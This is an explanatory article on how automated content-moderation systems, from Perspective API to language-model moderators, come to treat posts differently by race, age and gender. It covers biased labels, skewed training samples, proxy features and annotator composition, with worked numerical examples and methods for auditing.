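# Race, age and gender bias in automated content moderation: how models learn it, how to trace it and how to monitor it

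## What automated moderation does and what it means for it to discriminate

Content moderation means checking what people post online against the law and a platform's rules, and deciding what happens to each post. *Inside content moderation* (Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn) lists restricting, amplifying and deleting posts among the possible outcomes. There are far more posts than people could read, so algorithms sort most of them, act on some automatically and pass the unclear or sensitive ones to human moderators.

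Automated moderation systems can treat people differently by race, age or gender. A system may remove one group's harmless posts more often than another's, or leave up abuse of one group that it would remove if the abuse targeted another. It can do this without any record of these traits, because the wording of a post carries information about its author. Special rapporteurs and representatives of the United Nations and three regional organisations warned in a 2025 declaration that AI moderation can lead to "over-removal, discrimination and censorship". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, quotes the declaration in a July 2026 review and calls such failures a predictable result of automating judgements about language and identity at scale.

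### From a post to a decision

Most moderation systems separate prediction from action. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, an AI model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech. A separate system then determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers (Meta, 2022).

The prediction is often a number. A toxicity classifier, for example, is a model trained on labelled examples to score how abusive a text is. The best known is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which scores short texts between 0 and 1. A threshold turns that score into a decision. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a guide to comment software that used Perspective, describes a simple example with a default threshold of 0.8. A commenter whose text scores higher gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores too high, the software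 withholds it until a moderator, who can see the score, accepts or rejects it.

Large platforms have more options than this. Meta often reduces the distribution of posts that do not meet its standard for removal, as part of an approach it calls "remove, reduce and inform", according to Meta's *Taking action*. Authors can see that a post has been removed, but may never learn that fewer people saw it. To take invented figures, a platform might remove every post that scores above 0.95, send those between 0.70 and 0.95 to reviewers and leave the rest alone. If a classifier scores a harmless post at 0.72 instead of 0.68 because of its dialect, the post goes to reviewers. A rise from 0.30 to 0.34 would not change the decision, so an investigator has to look at decisions as well as scores.

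A lower threshold catches more abuse but removes more harmless posts, and a higher one does the reverse. Choosing a threshold is harder because the scores have no plain meaning, as *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found in a review drawing on 241 papers that use or study the service. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a data set that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real stream of comments. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that four in five comments with that score are abusive, although the Coral software showed it to moderators as a "Toxic Probability Score". Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity by a comment's likely effect, which is to drive someone out of a discussion through rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness. That definition does not match any particular platform's rules, since many rude comments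 break no rule and some hateful ones are polite.

Human reviewers make the final decision on uncertain posts, and Meta's technology learns from those decisions, so a reviewer's habits can also end up in the model.

### From toxicity classifiers to language-model moderators

Platforms automated moderation long before they used machine learning of this kind. EFF traces the practice back to spam filters, lists of banned words and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. In 2017 Facebook described its use of AI against violent extremist content. In 2020 the pandemic suddenly shrank the human moderation workforce while social media use rose, and the automation that platforms adopted in response became permanent.

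Perspective dates from 2017 as well. Hartmann and colleagues report that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw is now retiring it. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain active until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not offer direct help with migration. Jigsaw attributes the decision to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool.

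The closure matters because much of what researchers know about bias in moderation comes from studying Perspective. Jigsaw retrained the model without fixed version numbers, and one later rescoring of a standard test set moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic. After December, nobody will be able to rerun an old measurement. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million text snippets so some comparison will still be possible. Jigsaw never documented who labelled the training data or what instructions they followed, so outsiders could measure a disparity in the tool but not find its cause.

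Many of Perspective's successors are language-model moderators, which are large language models that judge content against a policy either written into the prompt or learned in training. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) audited several of these systems, which reach decisions in different ways. Google's ShieldGemma takes a post and a written policy, and uses the probability it gives to the answer "Yes" as the score, with a cut-off at 0.5. Meta's Llama Guard 3 returns a safe or unsafe verdict and one of 14 hazard categories. OpenAI's Omni-Moderation returns a score for each category, and the customer sets the threshold. A general-purpose model can write out a verdict with its reasons. Some systems therefore still have an explicit threshold, while in others the cut-off is inside the model and no operator sets it.

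When a model moderates from a written policy, a platform can change a rule by editing the text instead of collecting thousands of new labels. But no policy covers every case, and when a post falls outside it, the model still has to classify it. Hartmann and colleagues add that the definition of abuse now depends on whoever writes the prompt, and that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions.

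Running a large model on every post is often too slow and expensive, so large models supplement smaller ones rather than simply replacing them. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which small, fast models screen every post and large ones review ambiguous posts, such as sarcasm or complicated harassment. In such a pipeline, a harmless post reaches the large model only if the small one flags it, and the large model then has to correct that error. Auditing either model alone would miss how their errors combine.

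Moderation is nevertheless shifting quickly toward AI. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announced a phased move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever the new systems consistently outperform the old ones in the company's tests. People will still write the policies and decide appeals against disabled accounts. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta would rely less on outside contractors as it made this change. By June, the Financial Times had reported that Meta planned to give AI more than 90% of the review workload for certain content formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

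### Who wrote the post, whom it attacks and whom it mentions

A protected attribute is a trait, such as race, age or gender, that law or ethics restricts as a basis for unequal treatment. It can affect a moderation decision through the author of a post, the person or group the post attacks, or a group the post only mentions. These three cases produce different errors, and an investigator has to count them differently, even though people often call them all "bias".

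Automated moderation can discriminate against the people who write posts. A classifier that receives only text isn't told the author's race, but the text may contain a proxy, a feature that isn't a protected attribute but carries information about one. A first name can be a proxy for gender or age, and dialect can be a proxy for race. African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many, but not all, Black Americans and by some others. Both Perspective and academic classifiers flag it disproportionately, according to the research that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed. The resulting harm is over-removal, meaning that the platform takes down posts that break no rule. The usual measure of over-removal is the false positive rate, the share of rule-abiding posts that the system removes. To check for discrimination, the investigator calculates this rate separately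 for each group of authors.

When the attribute belongs to the target, the typical harm is under-protection, in which the platform leaves up abuse aimed at a group. These errors are false negatives, and they have to be counted by the group targeted, regardless of who wrote the abuse. Perspective tended to miss hate against marginalised groups, especially hate that relied on background knowledge rather than open insults. A platform that sorted its errors only by author would miss this problem, because it could treat every group of authors identically and still fail to protect one group of targets.

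Automated moderation can also misjudge a post because it contains an identity term, which is a word that names a group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "elderly". In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because it named an identity. People who write such posts often belong to the group, but a journalist reporting on attacks against Muslims or a daughter asking for advice about her elderly parents runs the same risk.

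Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use to express pride or closeness, raise all of these issues at once. The word names a group and looks like an attack on it, and only the author's identity and the setting show that it is neither hostile nor against the rules. Chance and Chang tested eight language models on 300 posts that members of the communities concerned had labelled. None of the models agreed reliably with those labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. The general-purpose models in the test, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are much older than the best available in late 2026, so the result is weaker evidence about the newest systems than about the design.

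The same community can suffer both kinds of error at once. Stenzel and colleagues point to feminist and queer posts that platforms delete as "nudity" while misogynistic material continues to spread. Changing a single threshold cannot reduce both errors, because raising it would spare more harmless posts but also let through more abuse.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Unequal treatment of this sort can be direct or indirect. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. A platform would discriminate directly if it put each author's stated gender into a language model's prompt and the model then removed the same sentence more readily when a woman had written it. Indirect discrimination means applying the same practice to everyone when it puts one group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. The standard candidate is a classifier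 that reads only text and gives higher scores to harmless posts in African American English (AAE). American lawyers use the similar terms "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact", and legal systems differ on the exact tests and on the role of intention.

The distinction between the two is less clear than the definitions suggest. Some proxies follow an attribute so closely that relying on the proxy is nearly the same as relying on the attribute. Some posts also state the attribute outright. A model that receives only the words "as a Black woman in my sixties" has received race, gender and age, even if the system's documentation doesn't list them as inputs.

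Indirect discrimination also depends on whether a gap between groups is justified, which cannot be determined from error rates. A gap needs explaining, but whether it is discrimination depends on what caused it, what purpose the system serves and whether another system could serve that purpose with a smaller gap.

### A numerical example

Suppose a platform receives 80,000 posts from authors in group A and 20,000 from authors in group B. In each group, 5% of the posts break the rules, and the system misses 20% of those. Its error rates differ only for harmless posts, where it removes 2% of group A's and 4% of group B's.

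| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Rule-breaking posts | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 3,200 | 800 | 4,000 |
| Rule-breaking posts missed | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless posts | 76,000 | 19,000 | 95,000 |
| Harmless posts removed | 1,520 | 760 | 2,280 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Accuracy | 97.1% | 95.2% | 96.7% |

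In 100,000 decisions, the system wrongly removes 2,280 harmless posts and misses 1,000 harmful ones. That is 3,280 mistakes, so it is right 96.7% of the time. But it is twice as likely to remove a harmless post from group B as one from group A. Group B writes a fifth of the harmless posts but has a third of the wrongful removals.

Overall accuracy barely reflects the difference between the groups. Lowering group B's false positive rate to 2% would prevent the removal of 380 harmless posts but raise accuracy only from 96.7% to 97.1%. A system that removed nothing would score 95%, because 95% of the posts are harmless. The disparity is even harder to see in the average when the disadvantaged group is smaller. If group B wrote only 2,000 of the 100,000 posts, its doubled false positive rate would raise the overall rate from 2% to 2.04%.

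The example is simplified in that it treats removal as the only action and assumes that everyone agrees which posts break the rules and which group each author belongs to. Its 5% is also high compared with the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, which Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts at 0.20% to 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. And because the example sorts posts by author, its equal miss rates don't show whether either group is under-protected, since all 1,000 missed posts could be attacks on group B.

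Real platforms publish averages of this kind. The same report puts enforcement precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines this as the share of posts acted on that broke the rules, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. An earlier release, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), gives a much lower error rate because it measures mistakes against all content, of which less than 0.1% was removed incorrectly in a quarter. But users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in that quarter, and 0.1% of even 100 billion is 100 million. Neither the precision figures nor the 0.1% is broken down by race, age or gender.

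An average improvement can also hide a disparity. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that Meta, responding to criticism from its own staff in November 2026, said its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes on average than human reviewers. No public information shows how those gains are distributed across groups. In the example, an update that cut group A's false positive rate from 2% to 1.4% but raised group B's from 4% to 4.8% would also reduce wrongful removals by 13%, from 2,280 to 1,976. Group B would lose 912 harmless posts instead of 760.

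## How training teaches a model to discriminate

A gap like the one between groups A and B can enter a moderation model during training without anyone intending it. To train a toxicity classifier, developers collect posts, pay annotators to label each one as abusive or harmless, and run an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal weights until its scores fit the labels. The algorithm usually minimizes cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's label, averaged over all posts. For posts that the model cannot distinguish, this loss is lowest when the score equals the share that annotators labelled abusive. If they labelled 30 of 100 such posts abusive, the score that minimizes the loss is 0.30, even if the labels are wrong.

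The classifier therefore learns to predict how annotators would label a post, which can differ from whether the post breaks a rule. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) examines the general problem under American employment law. It warns that software that looks for patterns in past decisions can inherit the prejudices of the people who made them.

Researchers worked out how this happens in moderation mostly between 2017 and 2022, with small classifiers that today's models far outperform. The error rates they measured are history. The causes still matter, because platforms continue to train AI on human decisions, as Meta does with those of its reviewers. (A language-model moderator can also absorb prejudice against a dialect from its pretraining text, before anyone labels a post for it.)

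### Unfair labels

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets that many researchers used to train classifiers. Crowdworkers had labeled about 25,000 tweets in one collection as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and about 100,000 in the other as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Twitter accounts rarely state the author's race, so the study used dialect instead. A statistical model built from 60 million geolocated tweets and census data estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English (AAE). This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

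The researchers then trained a neural network on each collection. The network trained on the smaller one flagged as offensive 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in white-aligned English, the variety that the dialect model associates with white neighbourhoods. The network trained on the larger collection flagged as abusive 26.0% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled abusive, compared with 4.5% of such tweets in white-aligned English.

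The first network was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%), even though it misclassified 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive. This was possible because annotators had labelled nearly all the AAE tweets offensive. The network misclassified only 5.7% of AAE tweets overall, so those not labelled offensive can have made up at most about 12% of the total. Comparing accuracy by dialect would therefore have suggested that the network favoured AAE.

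The pattern carried over to tweets outside the training data. In a collection of 56 million, the networks were more than twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive or abusive. Because dialect is not the same as race, the researchers also used 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 survey participants who had reported their own race. Tweets by Black authors were 1.5 times as likely to be labeled offensive as tweets by white authors. One would expect a smaller ratio here, since many Black Americans write in AAE only sometimes or not at all. Both comparisons depend on the assumption, which Sap and colleagues did not test, that tweets in one dialect are no more abusive on average than tweets in another.

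Their experiment with annotators is better evidence that the labels were at fault. Three separate groups of crowdworkers labeled 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and the third was told the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the text said an AAE tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for those given the dialect and 30.1% for those told the likely race. Since the tweets were the same, what the workers were told changed their labels.

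The size of the drop is harder to interpret. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The instructions also told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and this hint may have caused part of the drop. The hint is correct, however, and the annotators of the original collections probably labelled many tweets without it.

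Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a similar pattern in five collections, including one that Davidson had helped to create. They trained a simple classifier on each collection, using counts of words and short phrases. They then ran each classifier on tweets by people who, according to the same dialect model, wrote mostly in "black-aligned" or "white-aligned" language. The table gives the share of tweets that received each main label.

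| Training collection | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,849 tweets, labelled by researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| 6,909 tweets, labelled by activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| 24,783 tweets, labelled by crowdworkers | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| 20,360 tweets, labelled by researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
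| 91,951 tweets, labelled by crowdworkers | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The racism label in the first collection is the only one that white-aligned tweets received significantly more often than black-aligned tweets, and it was rare for both groups. Expert annotators do not necessarily prevent bias. Feminists and anti-racism campaigners, recruited for their expertise, annotated the activists' collection, but the classifier trained on it still labelled black-aligned tweets sexist twice as often as white-aligned ones.

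Part of the gap could come from real differences in vocabulary. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained the same word. Most gaps shrank, and a few reversed. Among tweets containing a common sexist insult, the classifier trained on the largest collection labelled 7.4% of black-aligned tweets hate speech, against 2.7% of white-aligned ones. It labelled nearly all the other tweets in both groups abusive, so the disparity was in the severity of the label. The researchers had no independent judgement of which tweets were abusive, so some of the remaining gaps could reflect true differences. Taken with the annotation experiment, though, the results make biased labels a likely cause.

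Labels also depend on who the annotators are and what they believe, but not in a simple way. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts and then answered questions about their views. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in AAE and five contained only vulgar language. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts, with a correlation of −0.57. For the AAE posts, the correlation was positive but only 0.09. Black and white annotators did not differ detectably in how offensive they found AAE.

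A follow-up in which 173 people rated 571 posts gave similar results. Conservative annotators rated AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist. The evidence that annotators' beliefs lead them to miss anti-Black abuse is much stronger than the evidence that those beliefs cause over-removal of AAE posts. There is also little reason to expect that hiring more Black annotators would by itself correct the labels on AAE posts. Telling annotators about the dialect had a clearer effect in the 2019 experiment.

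In the same study, Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of those who scored low. The difference was just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.056), and Sap and colleagues call the analysis a pilot.

Biased labels alone could produce the gap in the numerical example. Suppose annotators label all 100,000 posts, wrongly mark as abusive 2% of group A's harmless posts and 4% of group B's, and miss a fifth of each group's rule-breaking posts. They would label 4,720 of group A's posts abusive (5.9%) and 1,560 of group B's (7.8%). A model that reproduced these labels perfectly would remove the same posts, including 1,520 harmless ones from group A and 760 from group B.

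If the developer tested this model against the same annotators' labels, it would score 100%, with no false positives in either group. An audit therefore needs labels that do not contain the bias it is testing for. Sap and colleagues also treated the original labels as correct when they calculated false positive rates in their 2019 study. If annotators had wrongly marked harmless AAE tweets as offensive, the networks' true error rates on AAE were probably higher than reported.

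### Skewed samples

A model can also learn to discriminate when every label is correct. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 comments in a training set are toxic, and an identity term appears in 120 of the toxic comments and 80 of the harmless ones.

| | Toxic | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the term | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Does not contain it | 880 | 8,920 | 9,800 |
| All | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

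A model with no information about a comment should estimate a 10% chance that it is toxic. If the model's only information is that the comment contains the term, its estimate should rise to 120 out of 200, or 60%. Calculating with odds gives the same result. The starting odds are 1 to 9, and the term is 13.5 times as common in toxic comments (12%) as in harmless ones (0.89%). Multiplying the starting odds by 13.5 gives 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

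At a removal threshold of 0.8, the term alone would not get a comment removed. Suppose the comment also contains a mild swear word that is three times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, and that the two words occur independently within each class. The odds that the comment is toxic rise to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%, and the platform removes it. With the same swear word but without the term, the probability would be about 23%.

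These figures are close to those in a real training set. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) studied a classifier that Jigsaw had trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. Together, these percentages imply that about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, which explains the high score for "I am a gay man".

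A neural network can in principle use the surrounding words to tell a self-description from an insult, but it learns to do so only if ignoring them causes enough errors during training. In the invented training set, harmless comments with the term make up 0.8% of the data, so misjudging them adds little to the total loss. In the Wikipedia data, toxic comments also tended to be short, so a brief, friendly sentence about being gay resembled them in both length and wording.

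Dixon and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the training data. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless, to balance the terms with the most lopsided use. As a control, they trained another model with the same number of randomly chosen passages. They tested the models on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting 51 identity terms, including "elderly", "teenage" and "female", into the same friendly and hostile templates.

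With the balanced sample, the total distance between the terms' false positive rates and the overall rate fell by 29%, while in the control it rose slightly. The mix of examples, rather than their number, was therefore a cause of the bias. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. But most of the variation between terms remained, so either the balancing was incomplete or something else contributed. Template sentences are also much simpler than real posts, and the study did not measure the effects on people who write real posts.

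A sample can over-represent a dialect as well as single words. Abuse is rare, so researchers often search for posts containing words from a list of hateful terms. Davidson and colleagues note that AAE was over-represented in the 24,783-tweet collection because AAE speakers used some of the listed words often. Annotators labelled 77% of that collection offensive, while the researchers who built the 91,951-tweet collection estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of all tweets are abusive, depending on the type of abuse. Such a collection gives a classifier many examples of AAE that contain listed words and few examples of ordinary AAE conversation.

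A model trained on a skewed sample learns a correlation that exists in its training data. Most comments containing "gay" in the Wikipedia data were toxic, and the model learned this correctly. The error was in using a pattern across many comments to judge a single one. On a forum for gay men, the correlation would probably not hold at all. Even where it does hold, relying on it means that a man who describes himself as gay loses posts because other people use the word to insult him. With unfair labels, by contrast, the annotators created at least part of the correlation between dialect and abuse.

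An investigator can distinguish these causes by asking people who know the dialect or community to relabel some of the training posts. If they often disagree with the original labels, the labels are the problem. If they agree, but the model still flags harmless posts that were not in the training data, the sample is a more likely cause. More data can correct a skewed sample if it includes the missing harmless uses, but more labels from the same annotators would only give the model more unfair judgements to learn from. Many collections have both problems, as the 24,783-tweet one probably did.

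### Why deleting the attribute does not work

Withholding race, age and gender from the model, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness", fails as a safeguard when other features carry the same information. The omitted-variable formula, a standard result in statistics, shows how a withheld attribute's influence moves to those features.

Suppose a platform trains a model on its reviewers' past decisions. The reviewers could see each author's name and photograph. Let *y* be 1 if the reviewer judged a post abusive and 0 otherwise, let *d* be 1 if the post contains a certain dialect marker, and let *g* be 1 if the author belongs to group B. A linear model that has both features is

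*y* = α + β*d* + γ*g* + *e*

where β is the weight on the marker, γ is the weight on the group, and *e* is a remainder that is uncorrelated with *d* and *g*. If the developer deletes *g*, the fitted weight on the marker becomes the covariance of *d* and *y* divided by the variance of *d*. Substituting the full model for *y* gives

Cov(*d*, *y*) = β Var(*d*) + γ Cov(*d*, *g*)

because *e* contributes nothing. Dividing by Var(*d*) gives the new weight on the marker:

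new weight = β + γδ, where δ = Cov(*d*, *g*) / Var(*d*)

For a marker that is either present or absent, δ is the share of group B authors among posts with the marker minus their share among posts without it. The deleted weight γ disappears only if δ is zero, which means that the marker carries no information about the group.

In the numerical example, suppose the marker appears in 12,000 of group B's 20,000 posts and 4,000 of group A's 80,000. Group B then wrote 75% of the posts with the marker and 9.5% of those without it, so δ is about 0.655. Suppose reviewers judge 5% of group A's posts and 11% of group B's abusive, and the marker itself doesn't affect their judgments. Then β is 0 and γ is 0.06. When the developer deletes the group variable, the weight on the marker rises from 0 to 0.06 × 0.655, or about 0.039.

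| | Score with the group included | Score with the group deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, no marker | 5% | 5.6% |
| Group A, marker | 5% | 9.5% |
| Group B, no marker | 11% | 5.6% |
| Group B, marker | 11% | 9.5% |
| Average, group A | 5% | 5.8% |
| Average, group B | 11% | 7.9% |

Deleting the group variable narrows the difference in average scores from 6 percentage points to about 2.2. Members of group B who do not use the marker then avoid most of the penalty, but members of group A who use it are now penalized too. Something similar could happen to people who are not Black but write in African American English.

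One marker is a weak proxy, but real text contains thousands. When the reviewers' bias depends only on the group, as it does here, the share of the gap that remains after deleting the attribute equals R², the proportion of the variation in group membership that the remaining features can predict. In the example R² is 0.36, so about 2.2 of the original 6 points remain. If names, topics, spelling and dialect together raised R² to 0.9, 5.4 points would remain. Deleting the attribute therefore helps least when a model is good at detecting subtle patterns in language.

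The same logic applies to neural networks, although they are not linear. When the model is not given the attribute, the best possible score for a text is the average of the scores each group would have received for it, weighted by the probability that each group wrote it. Every clue to the author's group changes these weights, which can change the score unless reviewers judged identical posts from each group alike, because then all the scores in the average are the same.

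Unawareness also fails when annotators see only the text of a post, as most crowdworkers do. Annotators who do not know the author's race cannot respond to it directly, so γ is zero. If they judge AAE harshly, the bias is in β, the weight on the dialect itself, and deleting a race column would not remove it even if the data had one.

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, use the same statistical idea to define proxy discrimination. A practice with a disparate impact counts as proxy discrimination only if it is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because of that impact. (The causal definition asks instead how an attribute's influence reaches the decision.)

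In one example, a life insurer's AI charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic tests for cancer risk. Membership predicts claims because people with a family history of these cancers are more likely to join. If the model already knew each applicant's genetic risk, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so the insurer is discriminating by proxy on genetic grounds. Its prices may also harm Black applicants, but membership would predict claims just as well if the model knew their race. On this definition, the racial effect is a disparate impact but not proxy discrimination.

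An investigator can apply this test to a moderation model by adding the author's group to it and checking whether the weight on the dialect marker falls. In the example, the weight falls from 0.039 to zero, so the marker was purely a proxy. But the labels in moderation are usually people's opinions, and the test can miss unfairness in them. If crowdworkers saw only text and judged AAE too harshly, dialect would predict their labels just as well after the investigator added race. The model would pass the test, although it discriminates against people who write in AAE.

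Prince and Schwarcz argue that unintentional proxy discrimination by AI is "virtually inevitable" when the law forbids the use of a trait that predicts the outcome and no permitted data capture the same information more directly. Removing obvious proxies only leads the model to less obvious ones. This argument fits insurance better than most moderation, because genes affect the risk of cancer, but there is no general reason why an author's race should determine whether a given sentence breaks a rule.

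Reclaimed slurs are an exception, because the speaker's identity changes what the word means. Davidson and colleagues compared tweets containing a slur that Black speakers often use innocuously. The classifier trained on the 24,783-tweet collection labelled 58% of black-aligned tweets and 65% of white-aligned tweets hate speech, so it barely distinguished between the two groups' uses of the word. Without information about the speaker, a classifier flags group members' innocuous uses of these slurs along with outsiders' abuse.

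Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, describes the resulting dilemma in which a decision-maker must ignore protected attributes to avoid disparate treatment but consider them to avoid disparate impact. Deleting proxies for those attributes does not resolve it, because many proxies are also relevant to the decision. For example, slurs and threats help a classifier find abuse even when their frequency differs between groups. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, calls such overlaps "redundant encodings" and points out that there is no obvious level of correlation at which a relevant feature becomes unacceptable. Setting that level requires a judgement about the system's purpose and cannot be reduced to a formula.

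Trying to remove an attribute from inside a model can even increase bias. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019) studied word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a neural network. Standard methods for removing gender from them could make a classifier of people's occupations more biased, because they left a less noisy signal of gender. A small change to the method fixed the problem. The task was not moderation, but the finding shows why developers have to measure the result of removing an attribute.

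### Whose standards the labels record

For many posts, no label is simply right or wrong, because reasonable people disagree about whether the post should stay up. Developers usually settle these disagreements by taking a majority vote or an average, then train the model on the result as if it were the correct answer.

Majority voting can almost erase a smaller group's standards from the labels. Suppose a fifth of the annotators belong to group B, and 80% of them would remove a certain comment, compared with 30% of the other annotators. A randomly chosen annotator then votes for removal with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 40%. Five randomly chosen annotators would produce at least three votes for removal 32% of the time, whereas five from group B would do so 94% of the time. With twenty randomly chosen annotators and a required majority of eleven, the chance of removal falls to 13%.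 A larger panel reduces random error, but it also makes the larger group's view more likely to determine the label.

*Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) studied this effect using the judgements of 16,221 American crowdworkers on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. It compared people who had rated the same comment and adjusted for other characteristics such as education and politics. The predicted probability of asking for a comment's removal was 33% for women and 30% for men. It was 39% for Asian respondents, 35% for Black respondents and 33% for Hispanic respondents, all higher than for white respondents. It was 33% for lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents and 31% for others. The odds of asking for removal were about 67% higher for respondents aged 65 or over than for those aged 18 to 24.

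The researchers then simulated moderation by teams of different composition. In each of 2,000 runs per scenario, they drew a team of 20 respondents. For each comment the team had rated, the recorded judgement of one randomly chosen member decided whether the comment stayed. The researchers measured "toxicity reduction", the percentage by which removals lowered the average toxicity of the comments as each group perceived it.

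As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. A team that matched the US population produced a larger reduction for women (17.5%) than for men (14.9%). A team that matched the published gender, age and education of Reddit moderators, who are mostly men, produced a smaller reduction for women (12.1%) than for men (15.0%).

Proportional representation did not equalise the results for everyone. In all four realistic team compositions, Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group, at 10.6% to 13.5%. The reduction for LGB users was 9.3% to 11.4%, against 14% to 18% for other users. When Chen and Lee replaced the single moderator with a majority vote of five, Black users remained less protected than white users until roughly 60% of the pool was Black. The figure for LGB users was about 70%.

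These thresholds are specific to the simulation. The respondents were paid crowdworkers applying their own standards, whereas professional moderators apply a platform's rules. The comments over-represented disputed cases, which probably enlarges the differences between groups. The confidence intervals account only for randomness in the simulation, not for how much the results would change with different respondents.

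The design may also exaggerate how much people protect their own group. Each comment had only about five ratings, so the person who decided to remove a comment could also have supplied some or all of the ratings that represented their group's view of it. Because people tend to remove what they personally find toxic, this overlap would create some apparent in-group protection even if the groups had the same standards on average. The effect would be largest for small groups, since a single person's ratings often represent the group's view.

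The voting simulations reduce this overlap but do not eliminate it. Most respondents had not rated most comments, so Chen and Lee estimated the missing votes with a model. They then adjusted the estimates to match how each group's removals had varied with its own toxicity ratings, which the overlap also affects. For the comments that each group found most toxic, the estimated votes reproduced 69% to 81% of the observed differences in removal rates.

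Toxicity reduction also does not count wrongful removals. A team that removed every disputed comment could protect all groups well by this measure while removing many harmless comments. The study therefore addresses under-protection, as each group perceives it, but cannot show whether a more representative team would remove fewer harmless posts in AAE. Chen and Lee also did not simulate changing a team's age profile. Their realistic teams of moderators were younger than the US population, and younger respondents asked for removal less often than the oldest, but how much this affects older users is unknown.

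## Choosing the groups and finding out who belongs to them

To calculate a false positive rate for group B, an auditor has to define the group and then find out which authors belong to it. Mistakes in either step can hide a real gap between groups or make one appear where none exists.

### Which groups to compare

An auditor usually starts with the traits that the law protects where the platform operates. User complaints or a known weakness in the training data may suggest further groups. To check for under-protection, the auditor needs to know whom a post attacks, which people can often tell by reading it. The author's race, age or gender is much harder to establish.

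Checking one trait at a time can miss discrimination against people with a particular combination of traits. Suppose a system removes 4% of harmless posts by Black women and white men, but 2% of those by Black men and white women. If each of the four groups writes the same number of harmless posts, the removal rate is 3% for Black authors, white authors, women and men, so separate checks by race and gender would show no difference.

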